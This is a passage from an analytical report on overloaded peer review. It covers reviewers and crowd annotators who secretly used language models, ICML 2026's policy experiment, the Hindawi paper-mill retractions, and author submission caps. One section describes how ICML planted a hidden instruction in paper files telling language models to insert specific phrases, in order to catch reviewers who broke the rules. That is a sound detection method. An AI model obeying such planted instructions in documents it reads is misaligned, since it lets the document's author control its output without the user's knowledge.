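where B is the value of an acceptance and the last term is the acceptance rate of safe papers minus that of exploratory ones, which depends on y.

Suppose, for illustration, that careful reviewers accept 30% of exploratory papers and 20% of safe ones, while quick reviewers accept 20% of exploratory papers and 40% of safe ones. An author values acceptance at 40 weeks of work, and an exploratory paper takes two weeks longer than a safe one. Safe papers are the better choice for this author once more than a sixth of reviews are quick. If AI tools sped up safe papers so much that an exploratory one took over four weeks longer, safe papers would be the better choice even if every reviewer were careful. Authors can therefore have a reason to abandon exploratory work before reviewers get any worse.

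Reviewers face a similar choice between careful and quick reviews. Quick reviews save more time when there are more papers to review. If safe papers that take little effort to write add to the load, more reviewers choose quick reviews, which makes safe papers even more attractive to authors. For some parameter values, the model has two stable outcomes. Authors may explore while reviewers check carefully, or authors may write safe papers while reviewers skim them. In the second outcome, neither group gains by changing first.

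Experimental evidence supports one assumption, that novel work has a harder time in review. *Winning Reviews* cites a 2016 study by Boudreau and colleagues, who randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel proposals got lower scores. But the study didn't compare hurried evaluators with careful ones, and the numerical examples in *Winning Reviews* are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has measured whether machine learning papers have become more conventional as reviewing loads have grown. The ICLR chairs describe a more extreme case, "paper-shaped objects" that AI tools generate for people who can't verify the claims in them.

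Because the model has two possible outcomes, a field's recovery could depend on the size of the effort. The benefits of a modest, temporary increase in the reward for careful reviewing would fade once it ended, because most authors would still be writing for quick reviewers. A larger temporary effort could have a lasting effect if enough authors and reviewers changed together, since exploratory work and careful reviewing would then each make the other worthwhile.

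## Reviewers and annotators who secretly use language models

The quickest way to review a paper is now to give it to a language model and submit the output. Many venues forbid this, so reviewers who do it have a reason to hide it, which makes them hard to count. The most complete evidence comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers caught some reviewers breaking the rules, tested those rules in a randomised experiment and then asked reviewers what they had done.

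### Two policies at one conference

In 2025 ICML banned reviewers from using language models. For 2026 it had two policies. Under the conservative policy, reviewers could not use a language model at any stage, except unknowingly through tools such as web search or a spelling checker. Under the permissive policy, they could use one to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper. In the examples ICML gave, a reviewer could ask a model to explain a concept, but not to summarise the paper or suggest questions for its authors.

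For 29% of the 23,918 main-track papers, authors insisted on the conservative policy. Kim and colleagues report that 16% of reviewers preferred the conservative policy, 34% preferred the permissive one and half were happy with either. Authors who demanded this ban for their own paper had to be willing to follow it as reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that the chairs did not put anyone who preferred the permissive policy under the ban. Apart from some late recruits, who had no choice, the reviewers under the ban had therefore asked for it or said they didn't mind.

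### The reviewers ICML caught

To find violations, the organisers added an instruction to each paper's file, hidden from human readers, that told language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. They then searched the reviews for those phrases and checked every match by hand. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000.

The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The chairs deleted these reviews and rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of the reviewers. The other 108 had no active submission linked to their reviewing. Fifty-one reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, so the chairs deleted all their reviews and removed them from the pool. The sanctions also reduced the conference's reviewing capacity. Agarwal and colleagues warned area chairs that they might have to find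 replacements, and that reviewers whose papers had been rejected might stop responding.

The 795 reviews are about 1.5% of the 53,000 written under the ban. This is a lower bound, because false alarms were very unlikely and the method catches only people who gave the file to a model and pasted its answer with little change. It misses anyone who reworded the answer, gave the model only their own notes or removed the hidden instruction, whose existence was public for almost the entire review period. Some models also ignored the instruction, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in the organisers' tests.

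The same search flagged 2.9% of the 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where the chairs took no action. The ban may have halved careless pasting, but most reviewers had chosen their policy, so the two groups could have behaved differently even without the ban.

### What reviewers admitted

In July 2026 the organisers sent an anonymous survey to reviewers and area chairs, and 1,486 people replied. Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban, 165 (22.5%) had used a language model. Of the 425 under the permissive policy, 155 (36.5%) reported at least one forbidden use. In this group, 24% had used a model to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify the paper's strengths or weaknesses. The policy didn't explicitly cover checking technical correctness, which 41% reported doing with a model.

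About 11,000 reviewers were under the ban, so ICML caught roughly 4.5% of them with the hidden phrases. That is a fifth of the share that admitted in the survey to using a model. The survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught. If the respondents were typical of the other reviewers under the ban, including the caught reviewers raises the share that used a model to about 26%.

But the respondents may not have been typical. Only about 7% of the reviewers under the ban answered. Let s be the share of respondents who admit breaking the rule, and let k be how likely a rule-breaker is to reply compared with another reviewer. If everyone who replies is honest, then

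true share = s / (s + k(1 − s)).

With s = 22.5%, the true share is 37% if rule-breakers were half as likely to reply as others, and 13% if they were twice as likely. Either is possible, because rule-breakers may avoid a survey about rule-breaking, while enthusiasts for language models may reply to influence the next policy. Kim and colleagues corrected for the large number of award-winning reviewers among the respondents, which gave 23.3%, but this correction can't account for a difference in willingness to confess.

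Kim and colleagues got a much higher figure when they ran 500 reviews from each of two randomly assigned groups through Pangram, the commercial detector that had earlier screened ICLR's papers. Pangram classified only 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers who reported any use of a language model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
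| Reviews that Pangram did not classify as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

Some of the gap between the survey and the detector could come from writing tools with built-in language models, whose inadvertent use the ban tolerated. Some probably comes from people who didn't confess. A further 124 reviewers said they weren't sure which policy they had been under, and Kim and colleagues suspect that a few of them were reluctant to say.

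Reviewers who acknowledged questionable use often blamed their workload, and one described a "sense of being overwhelmed by review load". Others said they hadn't known what was allowed. Among all reviewers who used a model, 76% said it saved them time and 12.5% said it took them longer. These explanations are self-reported, but they fit the rest of the evidence on overload. The ban deterred many reviewers, since 62% of the non-users who gave a reason cited the policy.

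### Why the policy hardly affected decisions

The experiment covered papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of them, 1,686 papers, to the ban and left the other 15,191 under the permissive policy. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the rest. Average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale, and reviewers were about equally confident in both groups.

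Reviews under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly higher. About half of the difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length, as one would expect from the padding trial at NeurIPS.

Papers under the permissive policy could still have some reviewers who were under the ban, which would shrink any difference. A second comparison avoids this problem by comparing reviews of the same paper. The organisers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers who were willing to review under either policy to one of the two, and 940 papers received reviews from both groups. On the same paper, reviewers under the permissive policy gave scores that were on average 0.002 points higher (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071).

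It would be easy to conclude that language models make no difference to reviewers' verdicts. The experiment doesn't show that, because it tested a rule that many people broke. If the rule affects scores only by changing how reviewers use language models, then

effect of the rule = share of reviews in which use changes × effect of that change.

Pangram's figures suggest that the ban changed about 13% of reviews. If so, using a model could have raised or lowered scores in those reviews by more than half a point, and the experiment would probably have missed it. Half a point is a lot when papers' average scores have a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the ban instead changed 69% of reviews, as the gap in reported use suggests, the largest effect compatible with the results is only about 0.1 points. Kim and colleagues rightly say that disobedience can't be the whole explanation, because the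 ban did change behaviour. But their conclusion depends on how much it changed behaviour, which is uncertain.

The experiment also can't measure the effect of reviewers who would use a language model whatever the rule, because they appear equally in both groups and their effect on scores cancels out. These reviewers probably include the people most willing to let a model make the whole judgement. The result is therefore mainly evidence about people who follow rules, and who mostly use language models for polishing and background reading when allowed.

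### Estimates from other conferences and surveys

Liang and colleagues (2024) made the first large estimate, finding that language models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. Their method estimates the share for a whole collection of reviews without classifying each one. Suppose a certain word appears in 2% of human reviews and 10% of AI reviews. If it now appears in 3% of all reviews, about an eighth of them are AI-written. Combining many words makes the estimate more reliable, but the method can't identify which reviewers used AI.

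Later estimates are mostly higher. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) lists published estimates of about 20% of reviews at ICLR and 12% at the journal *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026), which analysed samples from the same two venues, cautions that its percentages describe reviews with little human editing and probably understate AI-assisted reviewing.

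The 2026 round of ICLR received the most attention. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that Pangram's software classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-written and found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells this software, so it benefits from a striking number. As a control, Emi ran the software on ICLR's reviews from 2022, and it classified none of them as fully AI-written. But this control barely tests how the software handles reviews that a person wrote and a model then heavily polished, because reviewers in 2022 had hardly any way to produce them.

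Two detectors found signs of AI in most reviews of a sample of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers. They differed mainly on how often the reviewer, rather than the model, had supplied the judgement. *Sem-Detect* (2026) classified 5% of the reviews as fully AI-written and 61% as human reviews that a model had refined. Pangram's figures for the same sample were 24% and 32%.

Complaints from authors give some support to Pangram's classifications. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases in which authors publicly accused an ICLR reviewer of submitting an AI-written review. Pangram had classified 50 of these reviews as fully AI-written and only two as fully human. However, authors complain about the most obvious cases, and some may have checked Pangram's results, which were already online, before complaining.

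Emi also found that reviews with more AI text had higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting the model decide. Hurried reviewers may instead be both more lenient and more likely to use a model. ICML's experiment found no such difference in scores, but the two results are compatible if the effect comes from people who ignore the rules.

ICLR handled the problem differently from ICML. It allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for the result. The chairs ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-written. Area chairs treated these flags as one possible sign of a poor review, much like extreme shortness. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly marked as low quality would lose their place in the pool. In an earlier post, ICLR had also threatened to reject the papers of reviewers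 who posted false claims or invented references. Its retrospective doesn't say how many reviews were flagged, so it can't help settle the disagreement between detectors.

ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise, without judging the quality of their reviews. ICLR did judge quality, and didn't penalise AI use by itself. ICLR's approach is fairer to a reviewer who used a model well, but it takes more expert time. As the economist Alex Imas argues in a comment that Emi discusses, checking whether an AI-written review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper.

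Surveys outside machine learning also find widespread use. More than a third of respondents to a survey by the physics publisher IOP Publishing admitted using generative AI to write or improve their reviews, although many publishers forbid it. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* contrasts this with 12% in a 2024 survey by the publisher Wiley, but notes that IOP asked only physical scientists. More than half of the roughly 1,600 researchers surveyed by the publisher Frontiers had used AI in peer review, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026). The share was 77% in China and 31% in North America. The overall share was similar in the ICML survey, where 50.5% of reviewers reported some use.

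These figures include people who used a model only to correct their grammar, so the share of reviews whose judgments came from a model could be much smaller.

### Paid annotators

Crowd annotators have a more direct reason than reviewers to use language models, because they are paid by the task and earn more by working faster. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) tested for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They asked 44 workers to condense medical abstracts to about 100 words, for a dollar per summary, and analysed 46 summaries.

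Researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI text, using summaries that workers had written for an older study and new ones by ChatGPT. Of the 46 summaries that workers submitted for the new study, it classified 21 (46%) as AI-written, or 15 (33%) at a 98% confidence threshold. Keystroke records showed that five summaries involved no pasting, and the classifier labelled all five as human. The sample was tiny. The rate could also be lower for other work, because people find summarising tedious and language models do it well.

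Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) found similar results in a larger follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*. About a third of 168 workers on Prolific, a platform that researchers use to recruit participants, used a language model for the same task. The team then tested ways to prevent this with another 720 workers. Directly asking people not to use a model, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimated rate from 28% to 16%. A vague request for answers "in your own words" had almost no effect.

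Of 31 workers whom the strictest checks identified as using a model, only 11 admitted it. This is another reason to think that ICML's survey undercounted, although its respondents were anonymous and had no payment to lose. Researchers who disable copying and pasting to prevent model use also make detection harder, because they lose one of their best clues to who used a model.

Those estimates are from 2023, when language models were far weaker. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI-written ones. Researchers with more than five years' experience noticed them more often, which suggests that less experienced researchers missed some. The most common clues were an AI-like style and suspiciously fast work, and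 only five researchers had used a detector. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions. Nine of their own respondents admitted using generative AI for parts of the survey.

The experts whom companies hire to train their models are a more relevant group for AI oversight. OpenAI has thousands of contractors for this work, and several have lost their jobs for using AI to do it, as Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit them for AI use. These reports show that some trainers use AI and that companies object, but no published study appears to have measured how common this is among hired experts. ICML's reviewers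 may be the closest comparison, since they are experts who agreed to a rule and risked a penalty, but they were unpaid and had other work to do.

Language model use is also harder to detect in much annotation work than in reviews. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) points out that detectors depend on features of writing, which labels and ratings don't have. If an annotator uses a language model to pick the better of two answers, they submit only the choice, which has no writing style to analyse.

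### When judgements only look independent

An AI review that a conference openly commissions may be useful, but a hidden one replaces a human judgement that the conference thinks it has. Ordinary quality checks may not reveal this. In the Prolific study, summaries that the classifier labelled as AI-written kept more of the essential keywords than human ones (40% against 31%), but they were also much more alike. Someone checking the summaries one at a time would have preferred the AI-written ones and missed the similarity.

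Similarity matters because conferences ask several people to review a paper so that one can catch what another misses. If two of three reviewers paste in comments from the same model, and the model is as good as a person, the three will find no more errors than two people would. At the detection rate in the *BMJ* trial, they would find 49% of the major errors instead of 64%. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports a "hivemind effect" at ICLR 2026, where AI-written reviews listed similar weaknesses and questions.

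How many papers this affects depends on which detector is right. Pangram estimates that 21% of reviews are AI-written, while *Sem-Detect* estimates 5%. If each paper had four reviews and the AI-written ones were spread at random, about 20% of papers would get at least two of them at Pangram's rate, compared with 1.4% at the rate in *Sem-Detect*.

When reviewers use the same model, reviewing can also look more reliable than it is. Two committees that rely on the same model will agree more often, including when it is wrong, so a consistency experiment could show an improvement while fewer people were reading the papers. An AI developer who checks annotators by comparing their answers has the same problem, because annotators who copy from one model will agree with each other, and a careful annotator who disagrees will look unreliable.

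AI developers collect human preferences partly to correct a model's mistakes. If annotators take their answers from a similar model, its mistakes can be recorded as human-approved and reinforced by further training. The developer has also paid a person for an answer that the model could have given at much lower cost.

A conference that knew which reviews came from a model could count them as one opinion and look for another reviewer. A developer that knew which annotations came from a model could do the same, or give them less weight. An area chair who doesn't know may see four opinions on a paper that only two people have read, and have no reason to look for a third reader.

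## Paper mills, special issues and mass retractions

Paper mills are businesses that sell fabricated or low-quality papers, or authorship of them. They have sometimes taken over the editor's role too, whereas an editor whose reviewer secretly uses a language model has at least tried to find a real reviewer. The largest known case happened at Hindawi, a publisher of more than 200 scientific journals. The bad papers appeared mainly in special issues, themed collections that outside guest editors usually run. Hindawi and its owner, Wiley, have retracted more than 11,300 papers.

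### How paper mills sell publication

Paper mills depend on people who need publications for promotion but have little research to publish. *Is Hindawi "well-positioned for revitalization"?* (Zhang, 2023), a critical history of the case, reports that many of these customers in China work at community colleges, polytechnics and non-teaching hospitals. For Better Science (2022) describes "local partners" who use leaked personal data to find these customers. Most don't know what a special issue or a guest editor is, so the partners sell a simpler service, such as submitting a paper for the customer.

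*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% said they had bought or sold papers, let someone else write a paper for them or written one for someone else.

Other businesses act as brokers between authors and journals. Richardson and colleagues traced one, called ARDA, whose website lists journals in which it can guarantee publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. When a major database stopped listing some of these journals, ARDA dropped them and added others. One journal on ARDA's list, about HIV care, published an article on roasting hazelnuts. A broker can guarantee acceptance only if a journal hardly reviews its papers or the broker influences an editor.

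### Wiley's purchase and the growth of special issues

Wiley bought Hindawi in January 2021 for $298 million, about seven and a half times Hindawi's 2020 revenue of $40 million. Publishers Weekly's *Wiley Buys Open Access Publisher for $298 Million* reports that Wiley's reasons included Hindawi's "low-cost infrastructure". Hindawi's articles were free to read, and authors paid a fee for each one published, so its revenue depended directly on how many papers it accepted.

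Special issues supplied many of those papers. *The strain on scientific publishing* (Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues, 2024) found that Hindawi's special-issue output began to grow exponentially in 2020, just before Wiley bought the company. Zhang recounts that Hindawi's total output grew by 36% in its first full year under Wiley, with what Wiley's chief executive called "exceptional margins". One journal went from about 200 papers a year to 2,429 in the first ten months of 2022, mostly through special issues of about 200 papers each. Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates fraud, found this jump and told publishers to treat such growth as a warning sign, according to EdCentral's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster*.

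Publishing also grew elsewhere. Hanson and colleagues counted about 1.92 million articles in 2016 and 2.82 million in 2022, a 47% increase, across journals listed in both of the main citation databases. They found little or no growth in the number of working scientists. If that number grew by 10%, papers per scientist rose by 34%. This is another reason to be cautious about the growth of ScholarOne's reviewer pool.

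### How guest editors got around the checks

A special issue lets a journal bring in a guest editor who knows a topic and the people working on it, and who can use those contacts to find papers the journal might not otherwise receive. Wiley executive Jay Flynn explains in *Addressing Paper Mills and a Way Forward for Journal Security* (2023), and in his replies to readers' comments, that people with invented credentials, some using the identities of real researchers, became guest editors at Hindawi. Hindawi then gave them the usual independence to invite authors and make decisions.

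These guest editors worked with reviewers who were part of the scheme. Hindawi's investigators found reviews with duplicated text, reviewers who submitted their reports extremely quickly and a few people who wrote a great many reviews, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi and Wiley to retract over 500 papers* (2022). A paper could therefore have an editor and written reviews without anyone assessing it honestly.

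Hindawi ran more than 70 automated checks on manuscripts, but the main weakness was the people who handled them. In one case, a professor used a former student's email account to run special issues of two journals. Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems* reports that these issues contained nearly 300 articles, which the psychologist Dorothy Bishop called "mostly meaningless gobbledegook". In a comment on Flynn's post, Bishop argues that Wiley had wrongly assumed dishonest authors were deceiving honest editors, when some of the editors were dishonest too.

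Publishers had little immediate reason to look more closely. If a is the share of submissions they accept, F the fee for each accepted paper and c the cost of handling a submission, then

earnings per submission = a × F − c.

Closer checking raises the handling cost, c, and usually lowers the acceptance rate, a. Suppose, for illustration, that a journal charges $2,000 per accepted paper, spends $300 handling each submission and accepts 60% of submissions. It earns $900 per submission. If an extra check costs $100 per submission and reduces the acceptance rate to 40%, it earns $400. The check makes financial sense only if it prevents more than $500 of later losses per submission, and those losses are uncertain and may be years away. Hindawi's terms, as quoted by a reader of Retraction Watch, also ruled out "refunds of any kind", so retracting a paper didn't mean returning the fee.

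Fees don't always lead to this result. BMC and PLOS also charge authors, but Hanson and colleagues found no similar growth in special issues at either publisher. At Hindawi and MDPI, which both rely on special issues, journals with a larger share of special-issue papers had lower rejection rates. Frontiers also expanded its special issues, yet its rejection rate rose. A publisher that charges fees can therefore choose to be stricter, although it gives up revenue.

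### Who noticed and what it cost

According to Hindawi, the chief editor of one of its journals raised concerns about a special issue in April 2022. The publisher's research integrity team found suspicious people among the issue's reviewers, then found the same people at other journals. In September 2022, Hindawi announced that it would retract 511 papers from 16 journals.

Outsiders had noticed the problem earlier. Zhang writes that in 2021 volunteers began posting comments on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, and eventually posted thousands about Hindawi's special issues. James Heathers, writing as jamesclaims in *The Hindawi Files. Part 2*, argues that such scams were well known and had affected other publishers before Wiley reacted. The signs were often easy to see. Zhang mentions that a special issue about artificial intelligence in healthcare included an article on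 the political education of the Chinese Communist Party, which was submitted and reviewed in a single day.

Wiley told Retraction Watch that it stopped publishing special issues from mid-October 2022 to mid-January 2023, but Zhang found that some papers still appeared in them during that period. Wiley's management had said that the fixes were in place, but more than 200 special-issue articles from 2023 drew PubPeer comments about how the journals had handled them.

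Retractions had reached about 2,700 by July 2023, by Zhang's count. The total for 2023 was over 8,000 by December 19, according to Retraction Watch's *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). This was about four-fifths of the world's retractions that year, which had passed 10,000 according to a *Nature* analysis summarised in Medical Brief's *Record 10 000 research papers retracted in 2023* (2023). By May 2024 Wiley had retracted more than 11,300 papers (UKSG, 2024).

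The total is about 5% of the roughly 227,000 Hindawi articles from 2016 to 2022 in Hanson and colleagues' data. Hindawi selected the first 511 papers solely for their reviewers' behaviour, so the total isn't a count of proven fabrications. Some of those papers may report real research that never received a proper review.

Web of Science, one of the two main citation databases, also reacted, removing 19 Hindawi journals in March 2023. Many universities only give credit for papers in listed journals, so removal drives away honest authors as well as paper mills' customers. Wiley closed four of the worst-affected journals in May 2023 and another 19 a year later. It attributed the later closures mainly to other causes, such as low submissions. However, according to CAMD's *Wiley close 19 journals from Hindawi takeover*, 11 of the journals in this second group had lost their Web of Science listing,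 which may be why they had few submissions.

Wiley estimated that the affair would cost it $35–40 million in revenue in the year to April 2024, almost as much as Hindawi's entire revenue for 2020 but less than 4% of the revenue of Wiley's research division. Consistent with this estimate, the division's revenue fell from $1.08 billion to $1.043 billion that year, and would have been flat without Hindawi, according to *Wiley Reports Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2024 Results*. Wiley's chief executive left in October 2023, and the company later dropped the Hindawi name.

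### How long retractions take and how many papers they reach

The retraction dates give a rough estimate of how long Hindawi took to retract the papers. If the 11,300 papers came out at a steady rate between January 2021 and October 2022, and retractions were spread evenly between the dates for which there are totals, the average paper would have stood for about 22 months. If all the papers came out in 2022, the average would be about 16 months. About half of the retractions came more than 17 months after the chief editor raised concerns, so much of the delay followed the first internal warning.

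Hindawi was fast compared with other publishers. Richardson and colleagues studied 2,213 papers that shared images with other papers, a sign that the authors had not done the experiments as described. By early 2024, journals had retracted only 34.1% of these papers, although half were more than about five years old, so the median delay for papers like these must be longer than five years. Retracting about 8% of the remaining papers each year would produce roughly the observed share, and at that rate journals would take between eight and nine years to retract half of them.

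Richardson and colleagues also combined several experts' lists of suspected paper-mill products and found that journals had retracted 8,589 of the 29,956 papers, or 28.7%. Extrapolating from current trends, they expect that only about 25% of suspected papers will ever be retracted, which is lower than the present share because suspected papers are increasing faster than retractions.

| Type of paper | Time for the annual number to double | Equivalent growth per year |
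|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 5% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Suspected paper-mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |

At these rates, the number of suspected papers for each retracted one doubles every 2.75 years. This is probably the least certain result in the study, because people have also been looking harder for fraud. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that large-scale fraud may have existed undetected for a long time. The true retracted share could be higher, because some papers on the lists may be genuine, or lower, because experts think that most paper-mill products aren't on any list. If the lists contain half of all paper-mill papers and journals have retracted none of the others, the true share is about 14%.

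### What publishers have changed

Wiley added checks on guest editors, hired specialist staff and introduced AI-based screening. A newer Wiley tool flagged up to one in seven submissions to hundreds of its journals, according to a Retraction Watch report that Richardson and colleagues cite. Screening can help editors decide where to look, but it also adds work, since at that rate a journal with 1,000 submissions a year would have up to about 140 flagged manuscripts to examine.

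Fraudsters can move to another publisher when one tightens its rules, so publishers have begun to work together. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The STM Integrity Hub* describes a shared service for publishers and a joint campaign called United2Act. Smaller changes also make it harder to sell authorship. In a comment on Flynn's post, someone at IOP Publishing wrote that the publisher was close to refusing all changes to the author list after acceptance.

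The problem continued after Wiley dropped the Hindawi name. Retraction Watch's *A new journal record* reports that one journal published by Sage retracted 678 papers in a single round, taking its total above 1,500. Adya Misra, who works on research integrity at Sage, says in *A look behind the scenes of bulk retractions from Sage* that retractions have gone from rare to routine and increasingly come in bulk. In June 2026, ISMPP (2026), a society for people who work on medical publications, still described fraudsters getting into editorial positions, "review mills" supplying fake reviews, and paper mills adding well-known researchers as authors without their knowledge to make desk rejection less likely.

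### Whether more reviewers would have prevented it

A shortage of reviewers probably made the fraud easier. Guest editors who bring their own authors and reviewers save a publisher from having to send several invitations for each review. Short, hasty reports also attract less suspicion when many honest reviewers are overworked, though nobody has measured this effect.

The best evidence that scarcity helps fraudsters comes from *PLOS ONE*, a large journal whose publisher makes little use of special issues. The journal is supposed to assign editors at random, but Richardson and colleagues note that editors are hard to recruit and that authors can suggest them, so an author has a reasonable chance of getting a particular one. They flagged 45 of the journal's 18,329 editors for unusual patterns. These editors handled 1.3% of the papers but 30.2% of those that the journal later retracted. The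 flagging method explains part of this difference, since a high number of retractions was one reason for flagging an editor. However, 25 of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted, and many sent their own papers to one another.

Scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because most journals that struggle to find reviewers haven't had to retract thousands of papers. Fraud is also concentrated in certain topics. Richardson and colleagues compared six areas of RNA biology and found that journals corrected a similar share of papers in each, between 1.5% and 2.5%. Yet the retraction rate was about 0.1% for research on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9 and peaked at around 4% for microRNAs and cancer. If careless reviewing alone were responsible, the retraction rates should have been more similar. Paper mills seem to have chosen the topics where they could most easily produce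 or place papers.

Author fees gave Hindawi a reason to accept more papers, but large-scale failures can also happen under other business models. IEEE later retracted more than 10% of the papers it had published from 45 engineering conferences held between 2009 and 2011. As with special issues, small teams ran these conferences and decided which papers to accept.

A simple calculation shows why more honest reviewers would have had a limited effect. Let k be the share of a paper mill's submissions that go to editors who are part of the scheme, and p the chance that any other submission gets past honest review. Then

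share of the mill's papers accepted = k + (1 − k) × p.

If k is 50% and p is 20%, journals accept 60% of the mill's papers. Halving p through better reviewing lowers this only to 55%, while halving k lowers it to 40%. Extra reviewers would help most at journals with honest editors, and could do little in a special issue whose editor had already arranged the reviews.

Hindawi needed more people to check its editors, and much of that work didn't require expertise in the papers' subjects. Staff could have confirmed guest editors' identities through their universities and read a few papers from each special issue. They could also have looked for reviewers who appeared too often, a pattern no single reviewer could have noticed because each sees only a few manuscripts. Hindawi's investigators found the network after they built dashboards of reviewers' activity across all its journals. Wiley then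 had 200 of its editorial staff check every suspect paper by hand.

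## Caps, duties and payment as remedies

Ordinary staff could have checked Hindawi's guest editors, but judging a proof or an experiment takes an expert. A journal or conference that is short of experts can send them fewer papers or get more of their time. Most of the rules that editors and chairs introduced in 2026 reduce the number of papers sent to experts.

### Limits on authors

A limit on submissions per author is easy to enforce because software can count papers. For their 2027 conferences, AAAI limits each author to ten papers, and ICLR limits each author to 20, only one of which may have no author qualified to review. Some journals are much stricter. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) allows each author three manuscripts in any twelve months, with a fourth on request. The journal's submissions had grown by 19% in a year, and one scholar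 had sent it six manuscripts in four months.

If ICLR's two limits had been in force in 2026, they might have removed only a tenth of submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers that year, which is about 120 people if ICLR had three authors per paper, as ICML did. Even if each of them was ten papers over the limit and no two shared a paper, the limit would have removed only 1,200 submissions, or 6%. The one-paper rule would have affected the 8% of submissions that had no qualified author and came from people with several such papers. If each of these people had submitted two such papers, the rule would have removed half of those papers, or 4% of all submissions. The reported number of submissions nearly tripled for 2027, when both limits were in force, though it might have grown even more without them.

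The ICLR chairs write that their limit of 20 papers is far higher than they would consider reasonable. They set it high because junior researchers often can't control which papers their group's leader wants to co-author, and a low limit announced at short notice could have blocked their work.

The one-paper rule mainly disadvantages newcomers, along with established researchers from other fields whose publications don't count. Authors can evade it by listing a qualified researcher who did none of the work, a practice called gift authorship. The chairs are looking for such arrangements and set the 20-paper limit partly to prevent them on a large scale. The limit still leaves plenty of room for gift authorship, because someone who lent their name to 20 papers would have to write only six reviews under ICLR's minimum.

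Fixed limits also charge every author in full for a joint paper. If a professor has reached the limit, a student who has submitted nothing can't submit the paper they wrote together. Organisers could instead divide the charge, so that a paper by five people costs each of them a fifth of a submission, but then authors could raise their allowance by adding names. Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, proposes a rule between these two. Let N₁ be the number of papers a person may submit alone, and N∞ the most they may submit with any number of co-authors. Each person starts with a budget of N₁, and a paper with a authors costs each of them

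f(a) = N₁/N∞ + (1 − N₁/N∞) / H(a), where H(a) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/a.

With N₁ = 2 and N∞ = 20, each person on a five-author paper is charged 0.49, so each can submit four such papers. If the charge were divided equally, each could submit ten.

Shah uses H(a) because survey evidence suggests that readers give the lead author of a paper 1/H(a) of the credit, or 44% when there are five authors. Under equal division, someone who added four names to every paper could get credit worth 4.4 solo papers instead of two. Under Shah's rule they would get about 1.8, so adding names would gain them nothing. This assumes that employers discount joint papers as the surveys suggest. If a hiring committee only counts publications, four papers with added names are worth more than two solo papers.

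Shah is an editor-in-chief of the machine learning journal TMLR, which in June 2026 announced annual quotas per author. By then, the journal was receiving 500 submissions every 19 days, compared with about every 60 days before.

When authors exceed a limit, organisers also have to choose which papers to drop. If two authors are each one paper over and share a paper, dropping the shared one brings both within the limit, while dropping a different paper from each removes two. *Accept More, Reject Less* (2025) tested a method for choosing which papers to drop so that as many as possible are kept. It reports that the method avoided up to 19% of desk rejections on 11 years of ICLR data.

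### The cap at arXiv

On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its volunteer moderators check only whether a paper belongs there. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap. In September, arXiv received 40,363 submissions, nearly twice as many as two years earlier, and these generated almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators.

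Submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was a 4.4% increase, compared with an average of just under 3% a month over the previous two years. But October is a day longer than September, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%. A single month can't show what would have happened without the cap, but the cap clearly didn't produce a large fall.

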